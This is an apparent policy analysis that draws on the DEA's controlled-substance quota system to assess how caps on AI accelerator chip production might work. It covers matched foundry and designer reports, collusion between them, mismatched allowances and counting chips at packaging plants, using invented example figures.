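The DEA rarely changes its national totals during the year. By Brookings's count, it adjusted only 20 of 383 totals from 2021 to 2025, and six of those adjustments were cuts. An increase usually requires a public consultation that can take months. The agency has a faster route for drugs in shortage, which it used in September 2025 for its *Adjustment to the Aggregate Production Quota for Lisdexamfetamine and d-Amphetamine* (2025). In October, as the shortage entered its third year, it raised the total for d-amphetamine, Adderall's main ingredient, from 21.2 to 26.5 million grams. Filter's *DEA Raises Adderall Production Quotas for the First Time* reports that the agency denied that demand exceeded the old quota.

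The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in 2015 that the DEA had missed its deadlines for answering companies' quota applications every year from 2001 to 2014. The GAO could not establish whether the delays had caused shortages, partly because the DEA's data were unreliable. Its audit also reported that the DEA did not trust the FDA's shortage information, although the two agencies had to cooperate (Anson, 2026, *DEA Cuts Oxycodone Supply, But Raises Production of Morphine in Surprise Move*).

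Al Ramiah and colleagues want governments to adjust chip quotas as risks, demand and stockpiles change. The drug quotas suggest that adjustments could be slow even when a single national agency controls every allowance. Raising a quota late would do less harm with chips than with painkillers, but cutting one late could defeat the purpose of a safety cap.

The evidence on diversion, the leakage of legal drugs into illegal use, is harder to apply to chips. Before and during the opioid epidemic, the DEA routinely approved large increases in the national totals, so companies could keep accurate records and still make far too many pills. Brookings credits later progress mainly to controls on prescribing and to prosecutions. It also says diversion happens after drugs leave the factory, when doctors prescribe them and pharmacies sell them. Little may be diverted from factories because two sets of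 records deter theft, or because criminals have easier sources.

### Comparing the foundry's report with the designer's

In a chip version of this system, TSMC would hold the equivalent of a manufacturing quota and Nvidia that of a procurement quota. Nvidia would attach a permit to each order, as under a designer quota, but TSMC could start the wafers only if the register confirmed that TSMC also had enough allowance left. After delivery, each company would report the number of working chips to the register without seeing the other's report.

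The table shows six months of such a ledger for one foundry and three designers, using invented figures. The register would not contain the number of chips the foundry actually delivered.

| Designer | Permit | Actually delivered | Foundry's report | Designer's report | Gap between reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700,000 | 760,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 | 0 |
| B | 250,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 205,000 | 45,000 |
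| C | 100,000 | 110,000 | 100,000 | 110,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 1,050,000 | 1,120,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,015,000 | 35,000 |

The largest gap is harmless because someone at B just swapped two digits, which an invoice would quickly show. C's gap is smaller but comes from a real breach. The foundry's yield was better than it admitted, and C reported the 10,000 extra chips. With only the foundry's reports, the register would have found nothing wrong with any of the three orders. It also has to compare the foundry's reports with the designers' order by order, because the gaps for B and C partly cancel out in the totals.

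A's order is the most serious breach. A received 60,000 chips too many, but the register shows no gap because both companies agreed to report 700,000. The comparison therefore reveals only 10,000 of the 70,000 excess chips.

Collusion of this kind is a serious weakness because both companies would gain from it. At the earlier example's profit of $20,000 per chip, A and the foundry would have $1.2 billion to share. Value-added tax is better at deterring collusion because a business buyer wants an invoice to reclaim the tax, and the invoice exposes a seller that hid the sale. Under matched chip quotas, neither company would want a record of the extra chips.

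A treaty could give one of them a reason to confess by letting the chip regulator spare the first to do so, as competition authorities often do with cartels. A third company's records would also help. With eight memory stacks per accelerator, as in the earlier example, A's hidden chips would have needed 480,000 stacks beyond those required for the reported output.

Comparing a foundry's report with a designer's is of little use when the same company files both, as Intel would if it made an accelerator of its own design. The comparison also fails when two companies report the same number but one of them lies about something else. TSMC and Sophgo could have reported the same number of dies without the register showing that the dies were going to Huawei.

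### Allowances that do not match

Two quotas can also leave output below the cap. Suppose foundries F and G have annual allowances of 1.8 million and 0.3 million accelerators. Designers A and B hold permits for 1.9 million and can use only F, while C holds permits for 0.2 million and can use only G, perhaps because of export rules. (These figures are invented too.) Both levels add up to 2.1 million, but each foundry can make only the smaller of its own allowance and its customers' permits:

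F: min(1.8, 1.9) = 1.8 million
G: min(0.3, 0.2) = 0.2 million.

The world gets 2.0 million accelerators. A and B have 100,000 permits left over, and G cannot use 100,000 chips' worth of its allowance. At the earlier prices, the missing chips would have been worth about $2 billion more to buyers than they cost to make. A government concerned only with safety might not mind, but the designers would have a good argument for loosening the system.

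Such mismatches would be hard to correct under rules like the DEA's. The agency has generally held that it cannot take unused quota away from a compliant company, so it asks the company to give it up. Companies have little reason to agree, because their future quotas depend partly on past production. A chip treaty could release any foundry allowance that had no orders by the middle of the year. It could also let unused permits roll over. If 100,000 rolled over, output could reach 2.2 million the next year, but the two-year total would still be 4.2 million.

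The timing of permits would also matter. In 2024 the DEA began releasing procurement quotas in quarterly portions. It abandoned the scheme within months, after many quotas arrived late and the morphine supply was at risk. A chip permit that arrived in November would be nearly useless if it expired in December, because the wafers would still be in the factory.

Foundries and designers could also block each other. If every allowance were fully committed, TSMC could not replace Nvidia's order with another designer's, because no other designer would have permits to spare, and Nvidia could not move its order to Samsung, because Samsung would have no allowance left. A dispute over price between TSMC and Nvidia could leave both quotas unused. Small errors by the regulator would also shift bargaining power. In the example, F's allowance is only about 5% less than A and B want, but they would have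 to bid against each other for it.

The extra administration could be manageable. Brookings reports that the DEA made about 4,000 decisions a year on quotas for individual manufacturing plants even before it divided those quotas by purpose in 2023. Twelve designers and four foundries could form at most 48 pairs, although each pair might have many orders. The work would grow if governments added separate allowances for prototypes, exports or military chips, because each allowance would have to match at both levels. In May 2026 the DEA proposed further dividing three of its quota categories into domestic and export quotas.

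The agency in charge may matter too. In *Fixing the controlled substance quota system*, Wosinska argues for moving the quotas from the DEA to the FDA. Her earlier work with Brookings criticises the DEA for treating supply mainly as a law-enforcement problem. A chip regulator whose only task was to prevent excess output would likewise have little reason to act quickly when allowances at the two levels didn't match.

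Brookings also recommends that where a quota exists mainly to give the DEA information, the agency should replace it with a duty to report. This simpler arrangement seems better suited to chips. If only designers held chip quotas but foundries still had to report every order, the register would find the same gaps for B and C. F could make 1.9 million accelerators and G 0.2 million, so no permits would go unused. A foundry quota would still protect against a register that issued too many permits by mistake or through fraud. A ceiling 20% above each foundry's expected output could provide some of that protection without normally limiting production.

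### States that answer for a count at foundries

A state could hold the only quota while an international team counted its chips at foundries. Suppose the United States has a quota of 1.8 million accelerators a year, covering all those made to its companies' designs, and the team counts 1.9 million in Taiwan and Arizona. The US government would be responsible for the excess even if every extra chip came from Taiwan. It could not understate the total, because the team would supply the figure. It would also have a reason to restrain Nvidia and Google early, and could use licensing law to do so.

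An independent count does not ensure that anyone acts on it, as Kazakhstan's oil output shows. The count could also come too late, so the treaty might require foundries to refuse American orders once wafer starts reached the US limit. TSMC would then have to turn away American companies, and Taiwan's government would have to support TSMC against the United States, which Taiwan depends on for its defence.

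The foundry would need to know each company's share as well as the national total. If the US government gave Nvidia and Google 900,000 accelerators each but told TSMC only the total of 1.8 million, Google could order first and use part of Nvidia's share. To prevent this, the government would have to send TSMC a list of company permits. Day to day, the system would work much like a designer quota, except that a government would be liable for the total.

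### Designer quotas counted at packaging plants

Counting a designer's chips at the packaging plant would leave the foundry without a quota and make false yield figures much less useful for hiding chips. Since TSMC packages most of its own chips, inspectors would have to do the counting themselves.

An unexpectedly good yield could also put an honest designer over its quota. If it ordered enough wafers for 500,000 accelerators at a 70% yield and the yield was 80%, it would get about 571,000. If designers had to store the surplus until the next year, they would have a reason to order slightly fewer wafers than they expected to need.

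A dishonest designer could send dies to a packager that inspectors did not know about, so foundries would have to report where they shipped every covered die. If a foundry reported sending 2 million dies to a plant that finished 950,000 two-die accelerators, the plant would have to account for the remaining 100,000 dies as rejects or stock. The foundry would have no allowance to withhold from a designer, though it could still delay an order for commercial reasons.
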